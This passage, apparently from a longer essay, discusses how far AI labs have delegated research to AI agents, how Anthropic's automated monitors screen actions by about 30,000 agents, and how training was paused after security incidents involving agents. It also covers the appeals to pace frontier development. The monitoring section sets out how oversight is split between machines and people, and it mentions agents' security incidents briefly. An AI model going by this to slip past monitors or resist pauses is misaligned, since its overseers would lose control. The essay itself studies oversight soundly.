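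Whose judgement would be final also matters. In the United Arab Emirates, the rulers of the seven emirates choose the federal leadership, the national assembly mainly advises, and most residents are foreign nationals who cannot vote. The country is therefore more like the example with twelve families than the one with ten million voters. Its rulers could keep every decision in human hands and most inhabitants would still not govern themselves. Even before AI, those inhabitants had little collective self-determination to lose.

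| | Robodebt | Albanian procurement | Emirati lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the ends? | Ministers and officials | The government | The rulers and their cabinet |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The debt stood | The government has not made this clear | The law stays as it is, according to the plan |
| Who can overrule the system? | Debtors in their own cases; ministers and courts for the whole scheme | Officials, with manual checks for losing bidders, according to Rama | The government |
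| Could they do without it? | Yes, but they would lose the expected savings | Yes, since people still run the process | Yes, since they are still developing it |

All three governments could do without their systems, so none has reached the point that premise 4 describes, and two have hardly started delegating. Advanced delegation is more likely to be found at the companies that build the technology, because they get the newest models first and employ people who know how to use them.

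### What it means for Claude to lead

In a report published on 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

The word "leads" has a narrow meaning here. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL0, the lowest level, people work without AI. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide how to address it, then develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5, but placed more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above.

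A researcher at AL3 might ask Claude to write one part of an experiment, check it, and then ask for the next. At AL4 she might tell it to find out why a training run has slowed down, fix the problem, and then report back, but she has still chosen the problem. The figure of 26% therefore means that people have handed over most decisions about how to do about a quarter of the work, not that Claude chooses a quarter of what Anthropic studies.

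Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, as it acknowledged, from internal records such as Slack messages. The models might give AI too much credit. Random errors would have little effect on the trend. Even if a third of the work rated AL4 should have been rated lower, the share would still have risen from under 1% to about 17% in six months. It would be harder to rule out a change in how staff describe their work in those records.

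METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. It estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR's researchers believed much of the increase came from AI itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the range of METR's estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

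The public cannot check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. His second reason is a good one if going faster is dangerous. But only a few evaluators can follow the reasoning, and everybody else has to trust them. METR itself said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Outside review can still make a difference. After reviewing Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research, METR (2026) expected the company to change the public version.

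### Who watches 30,000 agents

Anthropic also described how it supervises the work. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reads the agents' records afterwards, flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review, and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

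By default, the agents' actions go ahead, and a machine is the first to decide whether to block them. People see roughly one flagged record in 2,000. That could be an excellent use of their time if the 50 they see include the worst cases, but they depend on the machines to find those cases. The figures cover only this monitoring. The researchers who give the agents their tasks also look at the results and may catch problems that no monitor would detect.

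Anthropic says that human code review has become its new bottleneck, according to The Decoder. Suppose a piece of software takes 80 hours to write and 20 to review. If AI reduces the writing to 8 hours, review grows from a fifth of the total to more than two thirds, even though the reviewers work as fast as before. Any further large gain in speed must then come from the review. A company in this position has an ongoing reason to reduce human review, even if everyone there values it.

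Anthropic believes it is on a path where people keep "directional control" while companies of 100 do work that would once have taken 10,000 or more. Humans would still be in charge, but the direction of such a company would belong to 100 people, with fewer colleagues who might object.

### People still set the priorities

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities" and that people choose which findings to follow up and when to expand, halt or release a system. The company also said it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

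Some of its figures support the claim. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up very little of it. That finding is weaker than it looks because OpenAI measured the amount of text. An agent may write 50,000 words of code and then recommend in ten words that the team drop a project, and if the team usually agrees, the recommendation matters more than the code.

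By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours, where researchers could ask for help with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them because agents now solve many of the problems. Ending office hours removes one of the places where people learned from one another how the system works, which they would need to know if they had to run it without agents.

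No outsider has tested OpenAI's statement about priorities in the way METR tested the claims about speed. The statement is still plausible, because a company's leaders have strong reasons to keep control of decisions about products and billions of dollars of computing. It is harder to say whether their choices remain independent of the agents, because they increasingly choose between experiments that agents have run and summarised.

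### Stopping one model

Events in the summer of 2026 tested whether people could still stop AI training. On 20 July, after security incidents involving its agents, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with new restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

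These pauses are good evidence that the companies have not lost control. People noticed a problem and gave an order, and the training stopped. The order did not require a machine's approval, and the company bore the cost of stopping.

OpenAI's figures show that this power has a limit. On 7 August its managers placed further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by another 59.2%, but the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

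That may have been what they wanted, since the danger they faced came from Astra. It would be a poor result for someone trying to slow AI research in general. OpenAI concluded that discussions about pace should consider how companies use the computing power that new controls free up.

All of these pauses also followed trouble, so they show that people can stop after they see harm. They are weaker evidence of whether people would stop because of a risk they could not yet see. The companies made the decisions, and voters in the United States or anywhere else had no part in them.

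### Two appeals to pace the frontier

Employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight, according to the text reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow the leading companies together. They asked the American government for help.

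Their description of competition matches the example of the ten organisations, in which each does better by delegating, regardless of what the others do. Anthropic had taken the same view in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and it called for a verifiable global way to slow or pause development. Companies have an interest in this argument, because it excuses each of them from stopping first. OpenAI's summer pause shows that a company can stop alone for two weeks, but none has tried stopping for a year, which would cost far more.

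The letter is also an example of influence that automation could reduce. Employers listen to researchers partly because they need them. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and 200 threaten to resign. At present, their departure might delay the next model by months. If AI did most of their work, the delay might be only a few days, and managers could ignore them. Employees who want a way to slow development therefore have a reason to ask for it while their employers still need them.

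On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities so that safety measures could catch up. His three-step plan was to place outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinate the pace across the industry and seek international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* reported support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It also noted Amodei's condition that the plan should not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead in AI.

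That condition makes the plan easier to support but much harder to carry out. A company can slow down without falling behind only if its rivals slow down too, and the same is true of countries. Evaluators could help by showing each company that the others were keeping their commitments, but they cannot order anyone to stop. The first step therefore gives the public better information without giving it any new power.

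### The case against slowing down

Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Donald Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe.

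It is hard to see why companies would halt their own valuable work over a hoax. The argument that companies can pace themselves is stronger, since the summer pauses happened without a new law. It would be more convincing if the companies had paused before the incidents.

A better objection is that slowing down would delay AI's benefits. The Institute for Progress points out that more advanced AI could bring economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases, so nobody should take a decision to slow down lightly. If a pause delayed by six months a drug that would save 1,000 lives a month, 6,000 more people would die. The institute proposes that experts identify in advance which kinds of automated research would be dangerous and at what level. If a company crosses that threshold, it should have incentives to move its resources elsewhere, such as into spreading the use of existing AI.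 This would fit OpenAI's observation that computing power was quickly put to other uses. But the companies hold most of the information needed to set the threshold.

A people can also govern itself by refusing to slow down. Americans elected Trump, and if they understand the risks and prefer to go ahead, the speed of AI research depends on their judgement, as premise 1 requires. The five premises imply that a people should be able to change its mind later, not that it must be cautious. The employees complained that no one has yet built the tools for changing course, and someone who opposes any slowdown today could consistently want those tools to exist. People outside the United States have a different complaint, since the decision affects them and they had no vote.

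METR reported on 5 November that it had seen no convincing evidence that a significant bottleneck would hold back Anthropic's progress within the next 12 months, although it warned that it might have missed some. METR's work had started before Amodei's appeal and overlapped with it, so the doubled pace doesn't show that the appeal had failed. But if no shortage of computing power or data slows Anthropic's progress, people will have to slow it deliberately. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. A listed company can still pause its research, but its shareholders will be among those who lose money when it does.
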